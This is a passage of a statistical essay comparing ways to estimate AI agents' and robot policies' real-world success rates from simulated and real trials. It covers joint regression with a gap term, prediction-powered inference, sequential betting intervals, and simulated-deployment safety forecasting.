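Here *t* is the setting the team chose for a simulated run, and *θ* is the unknown best setting. The model has no separate *ε* because each result is a success or a failure with the stated probability *p*, which already determines the variance of a single result, *p*(1 − *p*). If the team runs the same case several times, the model also needs a term for that case's difficulty, or it would count the repeated runs as new cases.

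The support agent's gap, from 0.80 to 0.70, is −0.54 on this scale. A gap of −0.54 equals a different number of percentage points at other success rates.

| Simulated success rate | Real success rate | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 13 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |

This is probably a better default than a fixed loss of 10 points, but a constant gap on any scale is an assumption. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with human ones and found that simulated users underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. They also worked least well as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. To model a gap that changes sign with difficulty, the discrepancy has to depend on *x*.

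The analyst estimates the company's target, the mean success rate, by converting each condition's log-odds back to a rate and then averaging the rates, weighting each by its share of real traffic. Averaging the log-odds before converting can give a different result. If half the customers have a success rate of 0.95 and half have 0.50, the mean rate is 0.725, but averaging the log-odds and then converting gives 0.81.

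*Calibration for Computer Experiments with Binary Responses* (Sung, Hung and colleagues, 2018) presents a calibration method for yes-or-no results and uses it to infer unknown rates in a simulation of immune cells. Both the laboratory test and the random simulator record only whether a T cell sticks to a red blood cell after a brief contact. Matching individual results would make little sense, so the method matches probabilities. It fits a smooth log-odds curve to the laboratory results and an emulator to the simulated ones, then picks the parameter values that minimize the average squared distance between the two probability curves. In a test with invented functions, the theoretical standard deviation of the estimated parameter was 0.062 with 50 physical results and 0.044 with 100. The estimates actually varied more, because the theory leaves out the errors in the two fitted curves.

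Sung and colleagues chose this method partly because other researchers had found that Kennedy and O'Hagan's model often can't identify the tuning parameter. Their method estimates the parameter's best setting and the uncertainty in that estimate. A company that wants an interval for its success rate would still need the Bayesian model, or some other way to include the gap's uncertainty in that interval.

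### What the regression could add

The best argument for the joint regression is that it can predict performance in conditions that nobody has yet tested in reality. Suppose the support company teaches its agent to handle cancellations, and the agent succeeds in 60% of simulated ones. The 100 real conversations include no cancellations, so the company can't estimate the real success rate from them alone. If the gap between simulated and real success is the same as before on the log-odds scale, the regression predicts a real success rate of 47%.

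The width of the interval around 0.47 depends on how much the gap on cancellations may differ from the gap on the old tasks. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, the 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.58. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.72. The wider interval is appropriate if the company knows little about how gaps vary, and the simulated score of 60% does not show that uncertainty.

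The calculation also separates the sources of uncertainty, so the company can see what to test next. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 84% of the variance comes from the possible change in the gap and the rest from the small number of real conversations. Ten times as many real conversations on the old tasks would narrow the interval only to 0.25 to 0.70. Twenty real cancellations, if a little under half succeed, would narrow it to about 0.31 to 0.63. More simulated cancellations would hardly narrow it.

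The regression can also pool data from several systems. Multilevel (or hierarchical) models do this by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has little data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It models pass/fail results on the log-odds scale, with separate terms for language models, domains, tasks and repeats. They recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The joint regression would add a second source of data and a term for the gap, and each system could have its own gap, drawn from a shared distribution.

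Even without a gap term, these hierarchical models are "largely absent from AI evaluation practice", according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. The paper compares them with three other methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This supports pooling, though the comparison doesn't test whether pooling also works for the gap between simulation and reality.

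### One average and a prior for the gap

The simplest version of the joint regression, with one simulated average, one real average and one gap between them, shows where the extra precision comes from. The support agent succeeded in 80% of 2,000 simulated conversations and 70% of 100 real ones. We use success rates instead of log-odds because they are easier to follow and give nearly the same answer at these values.

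If the regression allows no gap between the simulated and real rates, it uses both sets of conversations to estimate one rate. The simulated conversations outweigh the real ones by 26 to 1, and the estimate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.009.

Suppose instead that the gap is unknown, with a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of *τ*. If we treat the simulated mean as exact, the prior for the real rate is centred on 0.80 with the same standard deviation. The real conversations give 0.70 with a standard error *s* of 0.046. The combined estimate is a weighted average,

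(0.80/*τ*² + 0.70/*s*²) / (1/*τ*² + 1/*s*²),

and its standard error is 1/√(1/*τ*² + 1/*s*²). The last column of the table gives the number of real conversations that would add as much precision as the simulation does under each prior.

| Prior standard deviation of the gap | Estimate | 95% interval | Worth of the simulation in real conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no gap allowed) | 0.80 ± 0.009 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 2,600 |
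| 0.02 | 0.784 ± 0.018 | 0.75 to 0.82 | 525 |
| 0.10 | 0.717 ± 0.042 | 0.64 to 0.80 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 0.702 ± 0.045 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 2 |
| Real conversations only | 0.700 ± 0.046 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0 |

All the narrowing comes from the prior, because simulation alone cannot show how large the gap is. An analyst who believes the gap is almost certainly under 4 points gets a narrow interval because of that belief.

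A sample of 100 real conversations also cannot show clearly which prior is right. Under the 0.02 prior, a difference of 10 points between the two averages is two standard deviations from the expected difference, which is unusual but not absurd. The data fit the 0.10 prior only about twice as well as the 0.02 prior. Yet the choice of prior greatly affects how often the intervals contain the real rate. If that rate is 0.70, intervals from the 0.02 prior would almost never contain it, while those from the 0.10 prior would contain it about 95% of the time.

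The joint regression is therefore a poor choice for estimating a single average. A trustworthy interval is hardly narrower than before, and to get a narrow one the company has to rely on its opinion of its own simulator.

### Learning the prior from earlier systems

The company is in a better position if it has evidence about the gap between simulated and real success rates. Suppose it has released four earlier agents, tested each in the same simulator, and later learned their true success rates from heavy use. The real rate minus the simulated rate was −0.08, −0.12, −0.09 and −0.11.

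The average gap is −0.10, and the standard deviation across the four systems is 0.018. A new system's gap could differ from the average because systems vary and because four systems give only a rough estimate of the average. The standard deviation for a new gap is therefore 0.018 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 0.020. The new agent's simulated rate is 0.80, so before any real conversations, the prior for its real rate is 0.70 ± 0.020.

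Adding the 100 real conversations gives 0.70 ± 0.019. The company would need about 600 real conversations to reach that precision without data from the earlier systems. This prior is as narrow as the 0.02 prior in the table, but it is centred on the gap the company has seen. This is the strongest numerical case for the joint regression, but it has two weak points.

One is the spread of the gaps, which is hard to estimate from only four of them. If the gaps come from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from 0.010 to 0.068. The standard error of the final estimate would be 0.011 at the low end and 0.039 at the high end. An analyst can allow for this uncertainty by replacing the normal prior with Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The final 95% interval then extends about 4.5 points on either side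 of 0.70 instead of 3.7, which is still half the 9-point margin from the real conversations alone.

The calculation also treats the earlier gaps as known. Measuring a success rate near 0.70 with a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,100 real conversations, so the approach would suit a company with years of traffic better than a robotics laboratory. If the company had only 100 real conversations for each earlier agent, each gap would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. Sampling error alone would then usually produce a wider spread than the one in the example, and the company could not tell from the four gaps whether the systems truly differ.

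The estimate can also be wrong if the new agent differs from the earlier systems, because those systems carry 83% of the weight and the new agent's conversations only 17%. If the new agent's true success rate is 60%, the estimate would typically be near 69%, with an interval that excludes 60%.

Real gaps can vary much more than the invented ones. On *SO-101 Bench*, every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, but the difference ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points. If the four earlier gaps had a standard deviation of 0.09, which is plausible for a range that wide, the final standard error would be 0.042, no better than if we used the 0.10 prior and ignored the earlier systems.

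### Published uses of the model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated how well an AI system will perform in use by fitting Kennedy and O'Hagan's full model, with a tuning parameter and a discrepancy, to simulated and real results. This seems true of language models, agents, robots and self-driving cars. Several studies use parts of the model, mostly for other purposes.

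The earlier work closest in aim to the joint regression is *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2018). It proposes a co-kriging model to estimate the probability of a crash or another dangerous event involving a self-driving car. The model uses four kinds of evidence, ranked by credibility: road tests, tests on a track with virtual traffic, pure simulation, and records from earlier versions of the car. One Gaussian process describes the least credible source, and others describe the difference between each source and the next. The analyst then averages the predicted outcome over the traffic situations that the car will meet. The model has no tuning parameter, and its scale factor between sources is fixed at 1.

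In a one-dimensional example with invented functions, a regression on four points from the true function had a mean squared error of 0.057. Adding seven points from a good approximation lowered the error to 0.0093, and adding 21 points from a crude one lowered it only slightly further, to 0.0087. The 95% interval missed the true function over a large part of the range when the regression used only the four points, but covered it almost everywhere once the points from the good approximation were added.

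Huang and colleagues also modelled a car cutting in front of the test vehicle. They used 500 results as the road data and made the simulated data by adding random noise to 1,000 results from the same source, including those 500. The combined model's mean squared error on other cases was 2.38, compared with 3.39 for the road data alone. This test was easier than one with a real simulator would be. The noise averaged zero, so the simulated data had no systematic error to correct, and half of it gave nearly correct results for cases missing from the road data.

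In *Virtual vs. Real*, a physical example from robotics, Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) tuned the controller of a cart that balances a pole. They modelled how badly a controller performed in reality as how badly it performed in simulation plus an error term, with a Gaussian process for each. As in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, they treated the simulator as almost free of noise. At each step, an algorithm chose between a one-second simulation and a 30-second real experiment, according to which would give more information per second about the best controller.

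Over ten runs, the combined method needed an average of 2.7 real experiments and about 12 simulations. A method that used only real experiments needed 3.5, and in four of the ten runs it failed to find a controller that kept the pole up. Simulated costs were systematically lower than real ones, so there was a bias for the error term to correct. However, Marco and colleagues were looking for the best controller, which an algorithm can find even if its cost estimates are all off by the same amount. An evaluator who wants to estimate a success rate needs to remove that constant error.

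*Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2025) also uses Kennedy and O'Hagan's (2000) model, which links a fast computer code to a slow one, to choose a design. The researchers, working at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt, combined earlier simulation data with a few runs of a test vehicle to tune its steering controller.

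Studies that estimate real performance from both simulated and real data have tended to use methods other than joint regression. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference, and *Sim2Val* (2025) applies the related technique of control variates to driving data. Of the 235 studies on automated driving that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% address ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality.

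Some work on language models is more loosely related. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) treats the difference between people's answers and a model's simulated answers as inherent, and gives wider confidence sets when the simulation is poor. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests AI agents that build scientific models. It finds that the agents confidently report wrong physical constants because they ignore the discrepancy between model and reality, a mistake also known from the calibration literature. It uses the idea of a discrepancy to grade the agents' own intervals, not to predict how the agents will perform in use.

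### Simulated A/B tests

The closest work to the joint regression for language models comes from Amazon. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares their behaviour. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) used simulated customers to try to reproduce 67 past tests of marketing material. Each test used 1,000 agents, each based on the profile of a real customer from that test, and a general-purpose language model was asked whether that customer would click. Every agent saw both versions, which made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller than with the agents split into two groups.

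The raw simulation exaggerated effects, and its average error was several times as large as the typical effect in the real tests. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of tests, but always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%. Even a repeat of the real experiment would agree with the original only 69% of the time, because the effects were small and the data were noisy. Hut and Masoero conclude that the result is not clear evidence of any skill at predicting direction.

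They then corrected the simulation with real data, in two phases:

1. For the period before each test, they simulated customers who saw only the existing version. The real behaviour of these customers was already known, so they could fit a function that converts simulated responses into real ones.
2. They simulated the test itself and passed the results through the fitted function.

The function was a logistic curve whose slope and intercept play roughly the roles of Kennedy and O'Hagan's scale factor and a constant discrepancy. On 16 of the tests, it reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, after subtracting the noise in the real results, so the typical error became about nine times smaller.

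The improvement is large, but the baseline was very poor. The real effects were small and the raw predictions much too big, so predicting no effect in every test would also have removed most of the squared error. The correction fixed the size of the predictions, but their direction is still in doubt. It also assumes that a function fitted to one version of a page will hold for a new version, and it has no discrepancy term to widen the interval if that assumption fails.

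Hut and Masoero list further limits. All the tests measured clicks on marketing material. They had also already finished, so the simulation could use the customers who took part, whereas nobody knows exactly who will take part in a new test. The agents also share one language model, so their responses may be correlated, which could make the standard errors too small. The support company's 2,000 simulated customers have the same problem if one model plays them all.

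They suggest using simulated results as a prior for a real experiment, then updating that prior with early data from actual customers. This would bring the method much closer to the joint regression, but they have not yet tested it.

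## The case for correcting the average without modelling the gap

The support company can estimate its agent's mean success rate with customers without knowing how the gap between simulated and real results varies by kind of conversation. It can measure the simulator's average error on the paired trials and subtract that from the simulated mean. This also requires no prior for the gap, whereas that prior determined nearly all of the narrowing when the joint regression estimated a single average.

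This method has been called prediction-powered inference since 2023, but survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator", as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*.

### Correcting the simulated average

Let *Y* be the real result of a case, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let *f* be the simulated result of the same case. The company has *n* paired cases with both results, and *N* further cases that it ran only in simulation. The estimate of the real success rate is

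average *Y* over the pairs + (average *f* over the further cases − average *f* over the pairs).

The agent succeeded in 70 of 100 real conversations. Suppose it succeeded in 82 of their simulated counterparts and in 80% of 2,000 further simulated conversations. The estimate is 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.82) = 0.68. The pairs suggest that the simulator overstates the success rate by 12 points, so the company subtracts 12 points from the simulated 80%. Equivalently, the simulated results suggest that the 100 real cases were slightly easier than usual, so the company subtracts 2 points from the real 70%.

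The estimate is unbiased, however poor the simulator is, as long as the company picks the paired cases at random from the same pool as the others. Both simulated averages then have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and the estimate's expected value is the real success rate. A simulator that passed or failed each conversation by coin toss would add noise but no bias. One that passed every conversation would have no effect on the estimate, because both simulated averages would be 100%.

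The condition about the pool is easy to break. If a language model invents the 2,000 scripts, they may be easier than real traffic, and the corrected estimate would then be too high. The company should build the scripts from logged customer requests and draw the 100 real cases at random from the same log.

### How much the simulator is worth

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. To reduce the noise, the company can multiply the bracket in the formula by a weight *λ*. At *λ* = 0 the company ignores the simulator, and at *λ* = 1 it applies the full correction. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. Statisticians call *f* a control variate, meaning a quantity that varies with the one they care about and whose average they can find easily.

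If the pairs and the further cases are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*Y*)/*n* − 2*λ* Cov(*Y*, *f*)/*n* + *λ*² Var(*f*)(1/*n* + 1/*N*),

where Var is the variance from case to case and Cov is the covariance between the real and simulated results of a case. This is smallest when

*λ* = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / (Var(*f*) × (1 + *n*/*N*)),

and at that weight it equals

Var(*Y*)/*n* × (1 − *ρ*²*N*/(*N* + *n*)).

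Here *ρ* = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / √(Var(*Y*) × Var(*f*)) is the correlation between *Y* and *f* across cases. The factor in front is the variance of the uncorrected real average, and the bracket is the share that remains after the correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes *ρ*² as the fraction of the variance in the real results that the predictions explain. With unlimited simulation, the correction reduces the variance of the average by exactly that fraction.

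This formula does not include the average gap. A simulator whose scores are 30 points too high on average can be more useful than one whose average is correct, as long as it gives lower scores to the cases that tend to fail in reality.

Suppose *ρ* is 0.30 for the support agent. With success rates of 70% and 80%, the real and simulated results agree in about 73 cases out of 100, compared with 62 if they were unrelated. Giving the simulation full weight produces a standard error of 0.052, worse than the 0.046 from the real conversations alone. The best weight, about 0.33, produces 0.044. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its last column shows how many real conversations would give the same precision as the best weight.

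| Correlation, *ρ* | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent real conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 188 |
| 0.76 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 225 |

At a correlation of 0.30, all the simulated conversations together are worth about nine real ones. That is a small gain, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the simulator. The table stops at 0.76 because pass/fail results with these two success rates cannot correlate more strongly. To reach 0.76, the simulator would have to pass every case that succeeds in reality and only a third of those that fail.

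### Estimating the weight from the same few trials

The company does not know *ρ*, so it has to estimate the best weight from its 100 pairs. With many pairs, this adds almost no variance, but with few, error in the estimated weight can add more variance than the simulator removes. Mani and colleagues show that the weighted version is certain to live up to its original paper's claim, that its intervals "always improve" on those from real data alone, only for large samples.

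For normally distributed data and unlimited simulation, they prove that the weighted method beats the plain average only if the correlation is larger than 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Pass/fail results are not normal, so these thresholds are a rule of thumb, but they suggest that the weighted method should beat the plain average for the support company, which has 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.30.

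The interval can be wrong even when the estimate is good. If the analyst picks the weight that minimises the estimated variance, then computes the interval from the same pairs as if the weight had been known in advance, the interval is always narrower than the one from real data alone. Mani and colleagues prove that this happens even when the true error is larger. In a test on protein data, with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labelled examples, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

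They correct this with cross-fitting. The analyst splits the pairs in half, estimates the weight on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias and restored coverage to that of the ordinary interval. But each weight comes from half the data, so the threshold rises to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), which is 0.14 for 100 pairs and 0.35 for 20. A team with 20 real trials and a correlation of 0.30 is below the threshold and would do better to ignore its simulator.

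### Choosing which cases to run in reality

The paired cases must be chosen at random, but they need not all have the same chance of selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues let the probability of selection vary by case and divide each correction by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. For example, if a case with a one-in-four chance of a real trial is chosen, its correction counts four times.

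A team can therefore run its real trials on the cases where the simulator is least reliable. In the most efficient design, the team selects each case with probability proportional to the simulator's typical error on that kind of case, and always runs the cases with the largest expected errors. This helps most when the errors vary a lot between easy and hard cases. It requires some knowledge of those errors before the trials begin, a cold-start problem that Angelopoulos and colleagues name as a practical difficulty.

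They also give a rule for when to leave the cheap source out. At full weight, it is worthless if its mean squared error is larger than the variance of the expensive results, and the threshold is slightly lower once its own cost is included. The support agent's simulator fails this test because it disagrees with the real results in 27% of cases, which makes its mean squared error 0.27, while the variance of the real results is 0.21.

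### SureSim on a robot arm

In October 2025, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested the method on hardware. Apurva Badithela and colleagues call their version SureSim. It gives the simulation full weight, and its intervals are valid for any number of trials, assuming only that every score lies between 0 and 1.

The robot was a Franka Panda arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and recreated the robot, table and cameras in a physics simulator. For the additional simulations, they used more than 2,100 objects from an existing library. Real trials could earn partial credit, such as 0.75 for a successful grasp without a correct release.

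They tested two control policies. One was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by refining random noise, trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired trials, and the researchers repeated it on 100 random draws from their data. The savings in the table are relative to the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow 90% interval without simulation.

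| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Average real score | Hardware trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | 0.25 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | None |

In the third case the robot almost never failed, so the simulator had little variation to predict. The difference between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores, so giving the simulation full weight would make the estimate less precise than using the real scores alone. This is awkward for developers, because they most want to certify good systems.

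The correlations in the first two cases were measured on averages of repeated runs. For the diffusion policy, each "trial" is an object's average over five real attempts, so 60 trials means 300 attempts. In simulation, the researchers averaged 20 runs from slightly different positions for every real starting position, because averaging repeated runs raises the correlation. A team that pairs one real attempt with one simulated attempt should expect a lower correlation.

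The gains are also smaller than expected from the correlations. By the large-sample formula, the diffusion policy's interval should have become about a quarter narrower, but it shrank by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. Much of the difference is probably because a guarantee that holds with only 60 trials requires a wider interval. More simulations could not make up the difference. For π0 with four positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

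The weakest part of the experiment is the pool of objects. The guarantee holds only if the paired and additional objects come from the same population, but they came from different collections. In the four-position test, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones, so the correction lowers the estimate by almost 5 points. This is an improvement if the library of additional objects is a fair sample of what the robot will encounter, but if those objects are merely harder to grasp, it is an error that the interval does not account for.

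Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger gain in another robotics experiment, using their manipulation benchmark, MetaFine. They estimated the grasping success of two policies from three separate sets of 20 paired trials each. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 points to 2.6 for one policy, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for the other. But their counts of agreements and disagreements between paired results imply correlations of only about 0.32 and 0.48. With correlations that low, even the best weight would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5% and 12%. Luck is the most likely explanation for the rest of the reduction, because three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably.

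### Intervals that leave out the error in the correction

Badithela and colleagues also examined the intervals from *Sim2Val*, the control-variate method for driving data. *Sim2Val* estimates the variance of the corrected average from the pairs, then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far from its mean. The inequality requires the true variance, and an estimate from a few pairs can be too small, which makes the interval too narrow.

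They checked this on artificial data with a known mean, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 additional simulated results. At the lower confidence levels, the control-variate intervals contained the mean less often than their stated confidence level, and the shortfall grew as more simulated results were added. This happened in the same settings where these intervals were narrower than SureSim's. Coverage also got worse in a test that treated one simulator as reality and a copy with different lighting as the simulator. Nobody has shown the failure on hardware, where the true mean is unknown.

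In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found a much larger failure in the evaluation of language models. A small, cheap model graded answers to 4,961 real user prompts, and GPT-5, the expensive grader, stood in for human experts. They used a small set of GPT-5 grades to fit a curve that converts the small model's grades into GPT-5's, then applied the curve to all the answers. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average grade.

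| How the interval treats the correction | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| No correction, raw cheap grades | 0% |
| Correction applied as if known exactly | 15% to 52% |
| Uncertainty estimated by refitting the curve without part of the data (jackknife) | 70% to 89% |
| Curve refitted on resampled data, with its remaining average error subtracted (bootstrap) | 93% to 99% |

A careful team could still make the mistake in the second row. With 1,000 answers and expensive grades for 5% of them, only 50 grades determine the curve. Computing an interval as if the 1,000 corrected grades were 1,000 observations ignores the error in those 50, which Landesberg and Narayan estimate at about 90% of the total variance. The support company would make the same mistake if it subtracted 12 points from its simulated score and kept the simulated score's standard error of 0.009.

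A correction can also go out of date when the system changes. The curve that Landesberg and Narayan fitted to one model's answers also worked for a larger model and for a changed prompt, but it overestimated the average grade of a model instructed to be unhelpful by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 expensive grades for each new system to check the old correction. The company is then paying for real trials of every version, which it hoped to avoid. Their figures also measure only how well the cheap grader can reproduce GPT-5's grades, not how well either agrees with people.

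### Learned predictors in place of paired runs

Pairing each real trial with a simulated one is often impractical. For example, a laboratory may be unable to measure exactly where a block lay on the table, so it cannot recreate the scene in a simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated result with a learned prediction. A model is trained on plentiful simulated or older data and a few real trials to predict a trial's outcome from what is visible before it starts. The average prediction over many real scenes then replaces the simulated average, and the real trials are used to correct it.

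The predictor can learn from any data, however biased. The estimate remains unbiased if the real trials and the scenes come from the conditions of use, and if each correction uses a predictor trained without that trial's result. Luo and colleagues use cross-fitting to meet the last condition without wasting data.

In one experiment, a Franka arm stacked a red cube on a green one. The researchers had 100 real attempts, 5,000 simulated attempts by a separate policy trained in the simulator, and 200 photographs of real starting positions that the arm had not attempted. The predictor only had to learn which arrangements are difficult, such as cubes far apart, and this carried over well enough to reduce the variance in every configuration they tried. In a driving test, they used results from the United States to help estimate a planner's error in Germany, and the variance fell by 15% to 20%.

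Luo and colleagues' best result, a 38.4% reduction in variance, is equivalent to running about 62% more trials. It came from a series of driving policies in which each version had more training data than the last. However, a full driving simulation stood in for the real world, so the result is only weak evidence about the gap between simulation and a real road. The test had 200 evaluations of the newest policy and only 257 further scenes. At the reported correlation of about 0.83, the variance formula gives a 39% reduction with that many scenes and 69% with unlimited scenes. Collecting scenes costs little, so this limit is easier to lift than most. The intervals are valid only for large samples, so it is unclear how reliable they are with the 20 or 30 trials common in robotics.

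### Stopping at any time

All the intervals so far assume that the team fixes the number of real trials in advance. In practice, teams check the results as they arrive and stop when the interval seems narrow enough, which makes ordinary intervals miss the true value too often. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) constructs intervals that stay valid however often a team checks, and uses simulators to narrow them.

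The construction treats each possible success rate as a claim to bet against. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before every real trial, stakes some of it on the result:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ*(*y* − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the claimed success rate, *y* is the result of the trial and *λ* is now the stake. If the claim is true, the bet is fair and wealth does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The team rejects every claim against which the gambler's wealth has reached 20, and the claims that survive form a 95% interval.

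Simulators influence only the stakes. Suppose they predict a success rate of 0.70, and the claim is 0.90. The recommended stake is −0.8, so a failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.72 and a success multiplies it by 0.92. If the true rate is 0.70, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 29 trials. If the simulators had wrongly predicted 0.95, the gambler would have bet on success and lost money, and the team would have needed more trials to reject the claim. The interval would have been wider but still valid, because the bet is fair at any stake when the claim is true. When a team has several simulators, the method gradually gives more weight to those that predict the real results best.

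In August 2026, Chen and Weng published *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, with tests on artificial data and on results from three robots. Their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. The comparison leaves out SureSim, which needs paired data that most of these tests did not have. It also leaves out the standard *t*-test, which sometimes gave narrower intervals but does not guarantee coverage when a team checks the results repeatedly.

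Physical simulation explains only part of these figures. For two of the robots, the "simulators" were invented distributions with various means and variances, unrelated to the machine. For the third, a humanoid, three variants of a real physics simulation did about as well overall as the large collections of invented distributions, and somewhat better in the first few trials. A broad set of guesses about the success rate seems to be enough to choose good stakes.

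Even at its best, this approach also can't improve the estimate as much as prediction-powered inference can. It uses each simulator's overall mean and variance, not its result on each case, so it cannot correct for a sample that happens to be easy or difficult. If the support agent's true rate is 70%, even perfectly chosen stakes would typically exclude only rates more than 11 or 12 points away after 100 conversations, while the ordinary interval extends 9 points either side. In return for the extra width, a team can stop testing whenever it likes.

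### What the modellers reply

Advocates of the joint regression can accept all of this and still object that the corrected average is too narrow, because it describes only the mix of conditions from which the team drew its real trials. Suppose half of the support agent's cases are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 90% of easy cases both in simulation and in reality, but on hard cases it succeeds 70% of the time in simulation and 50% in reality. The average is therefore 80% in simulation and 70% in reality, so the correction is −10 points. If hard cases later make up 80% of the traffic, the simulated average falls to 74% and applying the old correction gives 64%, but the real rate is 58%.

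The company could fix this by correcting easy and hard cases separately, as long as it has enough pairs of each. But if only ten of the 100 real conversations concern refunds, a full correction for refunds alone has a standard error of about 16 points, and ten pairs are too few to estimate a better weight. A regression can also use the other 90 conversations by assuming that similar conditions have similar gaps.

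The correction gives no estimate for a condition with no real trials, such as the cancellations. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge the related limit that a correction that is right on average may be wrong within subgroups. Luo and colleagues leave estimates for particular conditions to future work.

Defenders of the simple correction can fairly reply that the regression has no real-world data on cancellations either and relies on an assumption about how gaps carry over. The corrected average makes no such assumption, so a team that must defend one number to a customer or regulator has good reason to prefer it.

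The company could use both methods to estimate that number. In the correction, *f* could be the joint regression's prediction for each case, fitted without that case's real result, instead of a raw simulated result. The random real trials would then remove the regression's average error too. The regression would help by raising the correlation between *f* and the real results. If its assumptions about the gap were wrong, the interval would be wider, but the estimate would not be biased.

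## The case for realistic simulation checked after release

The joint regression and the corrected average both use real trials of the new system, which a developer may not have before release. The third approach doesn't require them. The developer makes the test resemble real use closely enough that the rate measured in the test can serve as the forecast, then measures the forecast's error after release.

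OpenAI published a detailed example, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, for instance by inventing facts or writing harassment.

### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
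2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, have a language model grade the replies, and record the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

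In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, step 2 is meant to make the discrepancy so small that it doesn't need to be modeled, and step 5 measures the discrepancy that remains.

The main argument for the method is that its test cases are representative. Conventional safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or selected because they cause trouble, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in use. A random sample of real conversations also includes situations that no test designer thought of, and a developer can cover more of these situations by replaying more conversations.

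The simulation stops after one reply, because the user's later messages responded to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Stopping after one reply is a serious limit for the invented support company. It could replay its logs to forecast how often a new agent misstates the refund policy, but it would still need simulated customers to forecast success, which depends on the whole conversation and on whether the customer comes back within a week.

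### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of them harmful content and most of the rest forms of dishonesty.

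The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

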